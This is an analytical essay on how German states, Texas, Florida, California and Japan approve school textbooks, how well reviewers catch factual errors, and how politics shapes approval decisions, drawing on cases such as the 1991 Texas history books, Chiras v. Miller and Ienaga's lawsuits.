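In 2004 Berlin became the first German state to abolish central approval. Its school law still requires textbooks to be free of factual errors, reflect current scholarship, fit the curriculum and not promote discrimination, but teachers at each school now have to apply these rules themselves. The accompanying regulations cover money more than content. If two books hardly differ in content and method, the school must choose the cheaper one. Stöber concluded that Berlin expected the change to save money.

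Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein followed in the 2008–09 school year. Saarland had already been accepting any book that Baden-Württemberg or Rhineland-Palatinate had approved, and examined only books made specially for its own schools. It justified abolishing approval by citing teachers' professional responsibility. Hamburg had issued only lists of recommendations, and stopped publishing them in 2009.

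In *Schulbuchauswahl und Lernmittelfreiheit in den deutschen Bundesländern im Kontext von Schülerpartizipation*, Hartung (2014) still counted twelve states with central approval and four without. The table shows how the states handled approval in 2010, with the later changes in Bavaria and Rhineland-Palatinate. Other states may have revised their rules since then.

| Arrangement in 2010 | States | Position in 2025–26, where known |
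|---|---|---|
| Full examination as the only procedure | Bavaria, Bremen, Hesse, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony | Bavaria unchanged in essentials; Rhineland-Palatinate now uses the simplified procedure for most subjects |
| Full examination for some books, simplified or blanket approval for others | Baden-Württemberg, Brandenburg, North Rhine-Westphalia | |
| Full examination only if doubts arose | Saxony-Anhalt, Thuringia | |
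| Rules under revision, simplified procedure planned | Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | |
| No central approval | Berlin, Hamburg, Saarland, Schleswig-Holstein | |

Stöber expected states to loosen strict procedures further, because they were beginning to judge schools by testing what pupils had learned and so had less reason to control textbooks. Rhineland-Palatinate has loosened its procedures, but Bavaria has not, and no further state gave up approval altogether between 2010 and 2014.

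Even where a state approves textbooks, schools have many to choose from. Hartung found 13 approved books for ninth-grade German in Lower Saxony's academic secondary schools. The teachers of a subject usually choose the book together. In Rhineland-Palatinate, a committee of three teachers, three parents and three pupils chooses, although a parents' representative told Hartung that some of the pupils never came to the meetings.

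### Would a list of forbidden faults be enough?

The states' retreat from full examination followed years of criticism from people who wrote and used the books. In 1987 the editors of the history teachers' journal *Geschichte in Wissenschaft und Unterricht* wrote that approval had become a nightmare for authors and publishers. Stöber reports that they wanted the state to exclude only what was indisputably unacceptable and to stop prescribing what a good textbook should be. The historian Karl-Ernst Jeismann agreed, and wanted the ministries to use a list of forbidden faults and approve every book that had none of them. He argued that the question of what makes a textbook good should be left to open discussion among teachers and scholars.

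Joachim Rohlfes, an author of history textbooks, made a sharper attack in 1998. He wrote that examiners measured each book against their own ideal textbook and political opinions, punished the smallest departures and decided behind closed doors. Authors could not discuss the verdict with them or appeal. He thought long lists of criteria made this worse because a petty or prejudiced examiner could use them to reject any book. He also distrusted committees because their members might push one another towards conformity. North Rhine-Westphalia set up a committee of 20 academics and teachers in 1972 but later returned to individual examiners. Rohlfes went further than Jeismann and preferred free competition, with teachers choosing books for their own schools.

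Two ministry officials replied in the same year. Christoph Stillemunkes, of the Hessian education ministry, said that approval secured a minimum standard by keeping out books that broke the law, indoctrinated pupils or had serious flaws in their content, and that it stopped the state from spending taxpayers' money on them. He added that it saved teachers work and gave them legal certainty, because they could use any approved book without rechecking it for these problems.

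Herbert Knepper, formerly of the ministry in North Rhine-Westphalia, was more concerned with the curriculum. He thought a state that did not check whether books followed its curriculum would undermine its own policy. Publishers would prefer to sell one book everywhere, and only a ministry that controlled access to the whole market, not a single school, could make them write for its state. Stöber pointed out that this argument convinces only people who want the states to have different curricula, and most Germans seemed to favour less variation.

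Each side had an interest in the outcome. Rohlfes had apparently had many bad experiences with examiners, and his opponents had worked for the ministries that ran the procedure. Stöber suspected that Rohlfes had drawn a caricature, or at best described individual cases. But the dispute is partly about the wording of laws, which legislatures can change. In Lower Saxony the law allowed the authorities to refuse a book only for stated reasons, and in Hesse they had to approve one that met the conditions. A publisher there could claim approval as a right. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the law only set out when the ministry was allowed to approve a book.

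Japan's experience reveals a weakness in Jeismann's proposal. Several of Japan's standards are already prohibitions, and one bans wording that pupils could misunderstand. That prohibition accounted for most of the early entries against Jiyusha's book, including those on the imperial dynasty claim and the bronze bell. A list of forbidden faults restrains examiners only if each fault is specific enough for two of them to recognize it independently. A ban on false dates would meet that condition more easily than a ban on misleading sentences. A list limited to such clear faults would also let through dull, confusing or badly organized books, which Jeismann was willing to leave to teachers.

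Stillemunkes's case for a minimum standard is compatible with a short list. Knepper's case is harder to reconcile with one, because checking a book against a whole curriculum involves much more than searching it for forbidden content. The two officials were defending different things, so a state could accept Stillemunkes's argument without accepting Knepper's.

### Why the courts saw no censorship

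More radical critics called any state approval of schoolbooks censorship. According to Stöber, the German courts decided in favour of the states. The constitution gives the states authority over how they organize schools, so press freedom, academic freedom and other basic rights give publishers, authors, teachers and parents only limited protection. If a book is refused, the publisher may still print it and sell it to anyone, but schools may not use it as a textbook. The states also had to put the main rules into laws passed by their parliaments, and by 2010 those with approval procedures had done so.

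The legal argument is sound but limited, because few people buy a schoolbook that no school may use. Publishers therefore have strong reasons to avoid a refusal, and Stöber found that they usually removed anything they thought an examiner might reject before they submitted a book. Courts cannot review these omissions. Stöber concluded that approval pushed textbooks towards the mainstream views of each state and period. He added that an unregulated market would probably do much the same, because publishers would write to please the largest number of buyers.

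## Do reviewers find the errors, and are approved books better?

Texas, Japan and Berlin all require textbooks to be free of factual errors. A board can count the errors its examiners report, but it learns about the ones they missed only when someone else finds them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outsiders who checked books after the examiners had finished. This evidence probably makes examiners look worse than they are, because critics tend to pick books they already distrust and newspapers prefer to report long lists of errors.

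### California's blank book

In 1964 the physicist Richard Feynman joined California's Curriculum Commission, which advised the state board on textbooks. *Judging Books by Their Covers* (Feynman, 1999), an extract from his 1985 memoirs, describes how the other members worked. They gave copies of the books to teachers and administrators in their districts, collected ratings and averaged them. Feynman did not know many teachers, so he read all 300 pounds of books himself.

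One company entered a set of three supplementary books but had not finished the third in time, so it sent a copy with blank pages between the covers. Six of the ten commission members still had ratings for it, and the average was slightly higher than for the other two books in the set.

Feynman thought that busy readers, knowing that many others had the same book, just put down a number. He compared the result to finding the length of the Emperor of China's nose by averaging the guesses of people who had never seen him. After he resigned from the commission, he spoke against a science book that explained a wind-up toy, a car and a boy on a bicycle with the same phrase, "Energy makes it go". His successor used the same reasoning to defend the book, answering that 65 engineers at an aircraft company had approved it. The board approved it too.

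Feynman published this story two decades after the events, and it flatters him. But the weakness he described is easy to recognize without relying on his memory. A list of faults with page numbers shows that someone read the book, which an average rating does not. Feynman brought such notes to the meetings, and the other members kept asking him for them. The Japanese ministry's numbered findings also show that someone read the book.

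### The Texas history books of 1991

In November 1991 the Texas board was about to vote on new American history books. A state committee of mostly experienced teachers had reviewed the books, told the publishers to correct some mistakes and recommended adoption. Then Mel and Norma Gabler, a conservative couple best known for attacking evolution in biology textbooks, gave the board a list of 231 factual errors compiled by Neal Frey, a former history professor who worked with them. According to *Texas Board Delays Decision on Error-Filled History Texts* (Viadero, 1991), more than half were wrong dates, but one book wrongly had American troops rather than Cuban exiles leading the Bay of Pigs invasion. Board member Jane Nelson checked the list and confirmed most of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Up in Arms Over Errors in Textbooks*.

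The board postponed its vote and gave the five publishers until 16 December to find every error and sign certificates of accuracy. Four did so, and the fifth said it did not have enough time. Viadero (1992) reported in *Texas Board Fines Publishers Over Error-Filled Textbooks* that the companies and the state education department found thousands more mistakes, bringing the total to over 3,700. In January the Gablers returned with more than 160 errors that these reviews had missed. One book dated the 1863 Emancipation Proclamation to 1963. The board approved the books 12 to 2, on condition that the publishers correct them, and imposed a $223,000 fine.

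South Carolina's reviewers, like those in Texas, had missed the errors. The state was about to adopt three of the same books when a board member noticed the dispute in Texas and had the decision postponed.

The certificates of accuracy were unreliable. In July 1992 the Texas board fined ten publishers $860,000 for errors in 27 new editions that the companies had certified as error-free, including some of the history books and books on physics, geometry and office skills. The fine was $3,000 for each factual error and $1,000 for each technical one (Viadero, 1992, *Texas Assesses $860,000 in New Fines For Textbook Errors*). Publishers complained that the state had counted some errors twice, once in the pupils' edition and once in the teacher's. Viadero puts the January fine at $647,000. The board had decided to triple its fines for errors reported after 24 January, which may explain why the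 July total was higher. When the history books reached schools that autumn, Mel Gabler claimed in Christianity Today's *Textbook Battles* (1992) that they still contained more than 500 factual errors.

These totals combine very different kinds of mistake. Salvucci (1992) reported in *Getting the Facts Straight* that experts and publishers later judged 90 to 99% of the errors in the history books to be typographical. That would leave roughly 40 to 370 errors of other kinds. But a typographical error can still mislead a pupil. One teacher's edition stated that the United States had easily settled the Korean War "by using the bomb", and the publisher explained that the words "could have" had dropped out.

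Salvucci, a historian who had submitted testimony to the hearings, thought the new books were far better than the ones they replaced, at least on Mexico and Mexican Americans. The teachers on the state committee had also told the board that the books were better, but the board did not believe them. The committee had proofread badly but may still have been right about which books to prefer. Salvucci also found that one book's account of the battle of the Alamo told only the Texan side, a fault that no list of errors would include because every statement in the account was more or less grounded in fact.

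### University readers and a hundred thousand errors

Texas tried specialist readers in 2001. More than 100 reviewers checked that year's science books against the curriculum standards, while science faculty at Texas A&M University reviewed them under an $80,000 contract. The faculty found more than 1,300 factual errors and hundreds of mistakes in spelling and grammar, according to the House Research Organization. That comes to about $60 for each factual error, even though some of the faculty checked the standards rather than accuracy. The result shows that a review can cover the whole curriculum and still leave many mistakes for a specialist to find. It doesn't prove that the other reviewers could not have found the same errors, because their main task was to check coverage.

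A year later the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, had a teacher and a university scholar read each of 28 social studies books. Patterson (2002), in *State Board of Education Public Hearing*, reported 533 alleged errors, or about 19 per book, and said that publishers had acted on 351. Some of those 351 may not have been errors, since a publisher may change a sentence because that is easier than defending it. That same month the textbook critic Sewall told Education Week that the books "may read like phone books" but mostly got their facts straight. He and Patterson could both be right, because a long textbook with 19 mistakes is still almost entirely correct.

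Counts were much higher in 2007, when reviewers found 109,263 errors in mathematics books intended for Texas schools. Publishers faced a $5,000 fine for each error, but only if it remained when classes began. Plait, in *Texas textbooks technically taxed*, joked that fines for all the errors would exceed $500 million. *More about Texas* (2007), a blog post based on a press report, attributes more than 86,000 of the errors to Houghton Mifflin. They included wrong sums, badly translated Spanish and answers that belonged only in the teacher's edition. The year before, reviewers had found about a fifth as many errors, and the state eventually imposed a single $5,000 fine.

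Here the reviewers did catch the errors before the books reached pupils. The total may include repeats, as in 1992, but even a much smaller number would suggest the publishers did little proofreading. The rules on fines gave them little reason to do more. In 1999, Education Week reported that Texas was considering penalties of up to $25,000 plus 1% of sales for major errors, but only for errors that publishers had already agreed to correct. A company could therefore submit a careless draft, let the state's reviewers proofread it and avoid a fine by making the corrections they asked for.

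A large number of errors did not prevent approval either. The Texas State Board of Education's *Conforming List, Instructional Materials Adopted By The State Board of Education* (2008) shows that the board adopted Houghton Mifflin's mathematics books on 16 November 2007. On the same day, it narrowly rejected the third-grade volume of *Everyday Mathematics*, one of the most widely used series in the country. Cavanagh's *Texas' Decision to Reject Math Textbook Reflects Debate Over Teaching Methods* (2007) reports that officials complained the book did not encourage pupils to memorize multiplication tables or work without calculators. A publisher can correct wrong answers by the following spring, but changing a teaching method requires writing a different book.

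### Estimating what both readers missed

All these counts include only errors that somebody found. If two people read the same book independently, the overlap between their lists of errors gives an estimate of how many both missed. The mathematician George Pólya described this method for proofreaders in 1976, and biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Suppose one reader finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the errors the first reader found. If the second reader is equally good at finding the rest, the 50 errors on the second list are about half of all the errors in the book, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the readers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 remain.

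The estimate depends on the two readers finding errors independently, and in practice it is usually too low. Some mistakes, such as a misspelled name, are easy for anyone to see, while others require knowledge that neither reader has. Both readers find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If the book in the example also contained 40 errors in medieval Chinese history, and neither reader knew the subject, their lists and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the book would contain 140 errors. Two teachers with similar training share more of these gaps in knowledge than a teacher and a university specialist do, so Patterson's pairs were a good choice.

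The estimate can also be too high. If the readers divide the book between them or concentrate on different subjects, their lists will hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly every error. False alarms raise the estimate too, because each reader tends to make different ones.

The number of new errors found by a second search shows little about how thorough the first review was unless we also know how many known errors the search found again. In January 1992 the Gablers had more than 160 errors that were missing from a list of about 3,700. Suppose they had found 1,600 errors, 1,440 of which were already on the list. We would then estimate that the earlier reviews had caught about 90% of the errors and that the books had contained about 4,100. If they had found only 320, half of them already listed, the estimated total would be about 7,400. The newspaper reports don't give the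 number of errors found again, so either estimate could be right.

A board could easily collect the figures it needs to estimate how many errors remain. Bavaria's ministry already receives separate reports from two examiners and would only have to count the faults that appear in both. The Texas Education Agency's *Proclamation 2024* (2023) takes 534 pages to list the corrections required in one year's books. The state's reviewers, the publishers and the public reported the errors, but the list gives only each error's location, a description and the required correction, not who found it. The agency could make the same estimate if it also recorded everyone who reported each error.

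### Outside checks in Germany and Austria

In 2007 Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organization that tests products, tested schoolbooks. According to Stöber, the results were rather devastating, with factual errors and poor teaching methods in many of the books. He thought they cast doubt on the ministries' claim that approval guarantees quality. But he cautioned that some of the criticisms reflected a different point of view or the simplification any schoolbook needs, rather than mistakes examiners had overlooked. He found the overall picture less scandalous than the press had suggested.

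Austria also approves schoolbooks centrally. Die Presse (2016) reported that economists found 233 errors in 57 geography and economics books for pupils aged 10 to 15. That is only about four per book, but few of the books' combined 6,000 pages covered economics. The academy of a political party, Team Stronach, sponsored the study and had asked what the books taught about entrepreneurship. The economists criticized "tendentious" explanations as well as false figures, and a reader with different politics might not have objected to everything they did.

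Counts like these would be more useful if the testers separated factual errors, such as wrong dates, from complaints of bias, because people disagree about whether an explanation is biased.

### The caption about "workers"

In the autumn of 2015 Roni Dean-Burren, a mother in Pearland, Texas, posted online a picture from a McGraw-Hill geography textbook. The caption said that the Atlantic slave trade had brought "millions of workers from Africa" to plantations in the American South. The publisher apologized and corrected the caption, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2015). Texas had reviewed its new social studies books the year before.

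An examiner looking for false statements could easily have passed this caption, since enslaved people did work on plantations. It misleads because it uses a word that normally describes people who choose their jobs and receive wages. In principle the Texas rules covered this, because their definition of a factual error included any error that would interfere with learning. But that definition is so vague that examiners could disagree about where it applied.

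In November 2015 board member Thomas Ratliff proposed letting the state appoint a panel of academics to check facts, but the board refused. Opponents said the panel would add bureaucracy and suggest that the existing process was unsound. One mentioned the "philosophical differences" that often arose between the board and professors. There was already a practical alternative, since any Texan could read the books and report errors at a public hearing. The Gablers had shown in 1991 how well that could work, but it relied on volunteers with enough time and knowledge to read whole textbooks.

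In *Fix Texas' textbook adoption process once and for all* (TribTalk, 2015), David Brockman, who had reviewed the 2014 books for a watchdog group, argued for using specialists. He said the state's panels had largely excluded university experts and included some people with neither relevant qualifications nor teaching experience. He preferred California's system, in which a separate panel of experts checks whether a book reflects "current and confirmed research". That test would cover outdated or unbalanced accounts as well as factual errors. The results from Texas A&M support his view that specialists find errors other reviewers miss, but they are weaker evidence that specialists would agree about whether an account is balanced.

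### Errors that turn up in the classroom

For years Texas had no dependable way to collect the errors people noticed in textbooks after approval. A review panel member told a Texas Education Agency hearing (2006) that publishers had their own reporting systems or used a trade association's website, and that teachers could not always get the corrections. In September 2008 the agency opened an email address for public reports and promised to publish the errors it confirmed, according to its notice in *Textbook Errors in Texas* (2008).

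The Texas Education Agency's *Inventory of Known Textbook Errors* lists mistakes that people reported. A mathematics supervisor in Dallas found a second-grade teacher's edition that gave the answer to a problem as 1/8 instead of 5/8. A teacher who works through the problems with a class is likely to notice such a mistake, but an examiner checking which topics a book covers could easily miss it. The agency still takes reports from the public. One entry in its *Factual Errors Report* is about a sentence for pupils to copy that contained the words "can represent" twice, which the publisher agreed to fix.

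The largest recent case involves Bluebonnet Learning, the mathematics and reading series that the state developed itself and the board approved in November 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the agency asked permission in January 2026 to make about 4,200 corrections, while four other publishers had asked for 16 in total. The requests included 547 replacements of images with licensing problems. Teachers had separately complained about missing pages, wrong answer keys and books that fell apart. An agency official replied that many of the errors were minor, that some recurred across several units and that Bluebonnet had far more components than rival products. The corrections covered more than 2,100 components, and an average of about two per component makes the total less startling. But without the number of components in the other products, we can't tell how much worse Bluebonnet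 was.

The board approved the corrections in February by nine votes to six. Vice-chair Pam Little, a former publishing executive, said that the state had fined some publishers up to $200,000 for errors, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas education board approves more than 4,000 corrections to Bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum*. This time there was no outside publisher to fine, and an agency official told the board that its rules did not specify what should happen when the state had published the errors, as ABC13's *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum* reported. By June, printing, shipping and disposal had cost taxpayers up to $8.4 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The agency dismissed the contractor responsible and changed its contracts so that contractors will pay for such errors in future.

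### Do better textbooks raise test scores?

An accurate book can still teach badly, so some researchers compare how much pupils learn from different books. Koedel and Polikoff (2017), in *Big Bang for Just a Few Bucks*, studied California schools that had chosen new elementary mathematics books in 2008 and 2009. They matched schools with similar earlier results and pupil backgrounds but different books, then compared later scores. Third-grade scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations higher at schools using Houghton Mifflin's *California Math* than at schools using the three other popular books. That difference would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. The gain is small, but choosing the better book adds almost no cost because schools have to buy a textbook anyway.

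Even after matching, schools that chose *California Math* may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure, such as having better mathematics teachers. A larger study, *Curriculum Reform in the Common Core Era* (Blazar and colleagues, 2020), combined data on textbooks and test scores from six states, including California. It found little evidence that average progress in mathematics depended on which elementary textbook a school used. Differences were somewhat larger where schools had used a book more, but still small. Many American teachers heavily alter the official book or combine it with others, which would make any difference between books harder to detect.

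Houghton Mifflin had also published the Texas books with more than 86,000 errors. The two states used different editions, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to judge how well a series teaches by counting misprints in its drafts.

Both studies compare books rather than approval systems. All four California books were on the state's approved list, so the results cannot show whether approved books teach better than rejected ones. Testing that would require comparing books that narrowly passed a review with books that narrowly failed, in schools free to use either. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, thinks states should leave the choice to schools or, ideally, individual teachers. It advises states that keep an approval process to drop checklists and reward quality over quantity. Small differences between books weaken the case for an expensive state review, but they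 also mean teachers would gain little from a wider choice.

### Reviews without the power to approve

EdReports offers American school districts an alternative to state textbook reviews. Teams of teachers score each textbook series against published criteria, and the organization publishes the reports free online. Foundations provide most of its money, and publishers do not pay for reviews. In its early mathematics reviews, in 2015, reviewers stopped once a series had failed the opening criteria on content. Leaders of mathematics teachers' organizations objected that this left much of a series unexamined, and EdReports then had reviewers read further. It also revised its reading criteria after reading specialists complained that it had given high marks to programs with weak or cluttered lessons.

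These replies suggest that EdReports responds to criticism, but not that its ratings predict learning. Its reviewers mainly judge how well a series matches the standards and how usable it is. Blazar and colleagues' results give little reason to expect highly rated books to produce much better test scores.

Sweden ended prior approval of textbooks in 1991, Finland in 1992 and Norway in 2000. Pupils' later results do not settle whether this was wise, because they differed between countries and many other things about the schools had changed too. Finland came top in reading in the first PISA tests, an international comparison of 15-year-olds, in 2000, while Sweden's scores fell over the following decade. Counting the errors in Swedish textbooks from before and after 1991 would be a more direct test.

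Publishers still face limits when approval ends. Stöber points to Britain, where central examinations influence and limit what textbooks contain. He also writes that when Prussia tightened its control in the late 19th century, books improved in small country schools, where they had been among the worst, but schools had fewer to choose from. If that pattern still holds, approval helps most where schools would otherwise buy very poor books.

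## How does politics enter the decisions?

The Texas examiners of 1991 missed wrong dates, but boards also reject or change passages that they have read closely and dislike. Political capture occurs when officials or organised groups use a review to impose their views instead of applying the stated criteria. It is hard to prove because a board can usually cite some criterion, and people who agree with a rejected book tend to suspect politics whatever the reason for the rejection. The most useful cases let outsiders compare the criteria, the examiners' findings and the final decision.

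### Treating an omission as an error

The 1995 Texas law let the board reject a book for factual errors but gave it no general power over opinions. In November 2001 the board tested that limit on *Environmental Science: Creating a Sustainable Future*, a high school textbook by Daniel Chiras. The Texas A&M reviewers had listed possible errors. The publisher, Jones and Bartlett, corrected some and defended the rest, and the reviewers accepted its answers. The education commissioner then recommended only this book for the advanced course, according to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the dispute, *Chiras v. Miller* (2005).

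Two conservative groups, the Texas Public Policy Foundation and Citizens for a Sound Economy, asked for another public hearing, and the board held one the day before its vote. TLPJ's *Chiras v. Miller*, the complaint that Chiras and two students later filed, alleges that the foundation submitted a 24-page critique that day, which the publisher had never seen. It also alleges that nobody who spoke against the book mentioned the curriculum standards it was supposed to cover. The board rejected the book ten to five, along party lines. A rival book from a small publisher, J.M. LeBel, failed a preliminary vote at the hearing, but the board approved it the next day after LeBel's president worked late into the night with agency staff to change the text. The complaint quotes the president as calling this a "book-burning" that was "100 percent political".

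The board's supporters told the House Research Organization that Chiras's book contained serious factual errors, presented only one side of disputes over acid rain and global warming, and set exercises that encouraged pupils to become activists. They wanted science books to drop alarmist statements or add opposing facts, such as the economic benefits of fossil fuels. They pointed out that the board had rejected only one book in six years. Opponents replied that the law required a book to cover the curriculum, not every side of every issue, and that the board was calling omissions factual errors to gain control over content. They noted that some board members had financial interests in oil and gas, and that the board had approved an environmental science book underwritten by the mining industry. Supporters answered that members are unpaid and have to earn a living.

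Every textbook leaves something out, so a board that counts omissions as errors can reject any book. A board could still reasonably object to a science book that recruits pupils for political causes. In the Chiras case, the board's rules allowed four grounds for rejection: poor coverage of the standards, poor manufacture, uncorrected factual errors, and content that clearly conflicted with the duty to foster patriotism and free enterprise. The fourth might have fitted the objections better than factual error did, but the board issued no formal findings, so it never had to say which ground it was relying on.

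Chiras and a student argued in court that the board had discriminated against a viewpoint, which the First Amendment often forbids. The appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that when a state selects textbooks for its own schools, the state is speaking and merely uses the author to convey its message. A government may favour its own views when it speaks, so an author has no right to neutral treatment, and a student cannot make the board choose a particular book.

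The judges did consider one possible limit, from a 1982 case about school libraries in which several Supreme Court justices wrote that officials may not remove books in a "narrowly partisan or political manner". Even if that rule applied to textbooks, the Fifth Circuit thought the evidence was too weak. The plaintiffs cited three public remarks by board members, only one of which was about the book. In that one, Don McLeroy called the claim that economic growth is the root cause of environmental problems "simply wrong", which could be a scientific disagreement. The chair, Grace Shore, said that the oil and gas industry should be consulted because it always got "a raw deal", but she did not mention Chiras.

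The ruling dealt only with the Constitution, not with whether the board had kept to the grounds that Texas law allowed. The board's silence also helped it in court, because the plaintiffs had to reconstruct its motives from newspaper quotations. The same court has since become less receptive to such claims. In a library case, the Fifth Circuit (2025) held that readers cannot invoke a right to receive information to challenge which books a library buys, keeps or removes.

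### Changing the standard after submission

A board can also change what a criterion demands without changing its wording. Texas had a rule that "most" words in a first-grade reader should be decodable, meaning that children could sound them out. In 2000 the board replaced its staff's figure for "most", 51%, with 80%. The number mattered because supporters of phonics, who teach children to sound out words, had long disagreed with supporters of "whole language", who encourage children to work out meaning from the sentence.

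Critics told the House Research Organization that the board had set out to judge content. Board members replied that the curriculum required 80% decodable words, and that scientific evidence showed early readers needed books in which a majority of words were decodable. But 51% is a majority, so that evidence supports the staff's figure at least as well as the board's. The board may have been right about how children learn to read, but it could have put the number in its call for books. Publishers that had followed official advice would then not have had to write extra passages at their own expense.

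Two years later, in the middle of a review, the board extended the deadline for publishers of social studies books to make final changes from June 2002 to November, the month of the vote. Manzo (2002), in *Texas Board Adopts Scores Of New Textbooks*, reports that publishers made so many changes, hundreds in all, that agency staff could not keep up and asked for written lists. Dan Montgomery, who called himself a conservative, was the only one of 14 members to vote against the books. He liked some of the changes, but he said that neither the public nor the board had had time to examine them, and that some went beyond correcting facts or matching the standards. Other members agreed with speakers who said that "errors of omission" justified changes, the same argument used in the Chiras vote a year earlier but now applied to books across a whole subject.

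### Prohibitions without definitions

Florida's education department refused 54 of 132 mathematics books in April 2022, the highest share in the state's history. The Florida Department of Education's *Florida Rejects Publishers' Attempts to Indoctrinate Students* (2022) gives the reasons only by category. Twelve books did not match the new curriculum standards, 28 contained "prohibited topics or unsolicited strategies", and 14 had both problems. The department refused 71% of the books for kindergarten to grade 5 and 20% of those for grades 6 to 8.

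The prohibited topics included critical race theory, which Florida defines as the idea that racism is built into American society and law to keep white people dominant. The unsolicited strategies included social-emotional learning, which is meant to help pupils understand their own and others' feelings. No formal rule banned it, as News From The States' *DeSantis* notes, but the department had sent publishers a memo asking them to leave it out.

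The reporters Ceballos and Brugal (2022) then read nearly 6,000 pages of the examiners' reports. In *Florida rejected dozens of math textbooks*, they found that only three of the 125 examiners had rated any book as poorly aligned with the rule on critical race theory, and that those three had objected to four books in total. One was a second-year politics student at Hillsdale College, a conservative college in Michigan, and another worked there as a civics education specialist. The third belonged to Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, and complained that one book treated climate change "as if it's fact". In its criteria, the department asked for examiners with at least five years' experience teaching the relevant grades. It said that all its examiners were qualified but did not explain how it had chosen these three.

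The reporters' count covers critical race theory, but the state's category also included social-emotional learning, and 26 books had failed to match the mathematics standards. The count therefore does not show that the other refusals were baseless. The department could also point to a real example, an algebra exercise titled "What? Me? Racist?". But the examiners' reports do not explain the decisions well. Examiners raised concerns about race-related lessons in 18 books, and the state refused 13 of these even though most of the examiners had rated them favourably. By late May the state had approved 19 of the 54 refused books, saying that publishers had removed "woke content", but it gave no specific examples.

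The following year, the state reviewed social studies books in a similar way but prohibited more. It banned critical race theory, social justice, culturally responsive teaching, social-emotional learning and any other "unsolicited theories" that might lead to indoctrination. Najarro (2023), in *Florida Rejects Social Studies Textbooks, Requests Edits for Others*, reports that publishers still had to represent many cultures but could not use culturally responsive teaching, which the state did not define. The state approved only 19 of 101 books at first. The total rose to 66 after publishers made changes, according to Education Week (2023). One of five sample edits the state posted removed a passage on the calls for social justice after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, with the explanation "unsolicited topics".

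Florida says in its defence that it warned publishers in advance, let the public comment and allowed companies to appeal or revise. Those are real safeguards, and publishers used them. But a company can't easily revise a book to satisfy a rule when nobody has defined the rule's key term. It has to guess what the term covers, submit the book and see whether the state objects. Japan's examiners had similar freedom when they applied a rule against confusing wording, which accounted for much of their list of objections to Jiyusha's book, but they at least identified each passage. A German-style list of forbidden faults would have helped Florida's publishers only if the state had also defined those faults.

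### When the government has an official view

The Japanese historian Saburo Ienaga fought the education ministry over its demands for 32 years. He first sued in 1965, after the ministry required him to rewrite his high school history textbook. He sued again in 1967 over its refusal of a revised version, and in 1984 over changes it demanded in the early 1980s. He argued that textbook authorization was censorship, which the Japanese constitution forbids. A Tokyo court agreed with him in 1970. In 1982 the Supreme Court set aside a later judgment in the same case and sent the case back on technical grounds. It later upheld the authorization system as constitutional.

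Ienaga did better when he challenged individual demands. The Independent reports that he contested dozens and won on four. In 1993 a court found that the ministry had been wrong to make him alter a reference to the Nanking massacre and delete a reference to rapes by Japanese soldiers. The ministry had argued that troops all over the world commonly rape women in wartime. *Supreme Court backs Ienaga in textbook suit* (The Japan Times, 1997) reports that the Supreme Court awarded him 400,000 yen in 1997 because the ministry had ordered him to delete a passage on Unit 731, an army unit that experimented on living people in China. The judges split three to two. The American Historical Association (1997) reported that the majority found scholars had already accepted the facts the ministry removed.

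Ienaga won these points partly because the ministry had made specific demands, which judges could compare with the state of scholarship. Chiras had only a vote to challenge. The two men also relied on different laws, which limits the comparison. Nobuyoshi Takashima, another Japanese textbook author, was less successful than Ienaga. He challenged changes to a chapter that urged Japan to pay more attention to its neighbours' feelings. He won in a district court in 1998, but lost on appeal and then in the Supreme Court, according to History News Network's *Nobuyoshi Takashima*.

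In March 2007 the ministry had publishers of high school history books remove or soften statements that the Japanese army had forced civilians to kill themselves during the battle of Okinawa in 1945. It argued that it was disputed whether the army had given such orders. Organisers counted 110,000 people at a protest on the island that September. In December the ministry accepted new passages that again described the army's involvement, though they generally did not say outright that it had forced people to die. This dispute does not fit well with Mitani's 2012 account, which said the ministry had shown restraint since the Ienaga rulings.

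The government has also written its position into the rules. In the 1980s, after protests from China and South Korea, it added a criterion that books must treat modern events involving Asian neighbours with regard for international understanding and harmony. Mitani, who supported a liberal approach to textbooks, thought it dangerous to ask the ministry to go further and enforce the neighbours' view of history, because a ministry with that power could later enforce a nationalist view instead. He thought major changes to the system were unlikely.

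Less than two years later, in January 2014, the ministry changed its standards for social studies. Textbooks must reflect the government's settled views, expressed for example in cabinet decisions, and Supreme Court rulings. The effect became clear in April 2021, when the cabinet approved written answers to a member of parliament. The cabinet considered "comfort women", the usual term for women made to provide sex to Japanese soldiers, appropriate, but said that "military comfort women" could mislead. It also objected to describing Korean wartime labourers in general as "forcibly taken" to Japan. Several publishers then changed these expressions in books that the ministry had already approved.

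A defender of the rule can say that pupils should know their government's position, and that a book may report other views beside it. The rule is also much clearer than Florida's prohibitions, since a publisher can look up the cabinet's position. But politics still enters, because a cabinet can change what textbooks say without revising the curriculum or persuading historians.

### The state as author and judge

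Texas's education agency went further and produced its own textbooks. Its Bluebonnet Learning reading lessons for elementary schools include Bible stories and Christian teachings. A kindergarten lesson on the Golden Rule, for example, draws on the Sermon on the Mount. Critics said the lessons favoured Christianity over other religions. Supporters said children need to know the Bible to understand literature and history, and that districts could choose other books.

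The agency that owned the series also organised its review. Its staff drafted the scoring guides and rated the people who applied to be examiners. Its commissioner, whom the governor appoints, made the recommendation to the board. The elected board was the main independent check, and it approved the reading lessons by eight votes to seven in November 2024, with three Republicans joining the Democrats in opposing them.

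One of the eight votes came from Leslie Recio, whom Governor Greg Abbott had appointed after a Democrat left the board before the end of her term. Recio was to serve for only a few weeks, until a successor chosen by the voters took over in January. Abbott had the legal power to fill the vacancy, and Recio was free to vote as she thought best. But Abbott supported the new lessons and his administration had produced the books, and with a margin of one, the vote of the member he chose was decisive. Waiting two months for the elected member would have avoided this problem.

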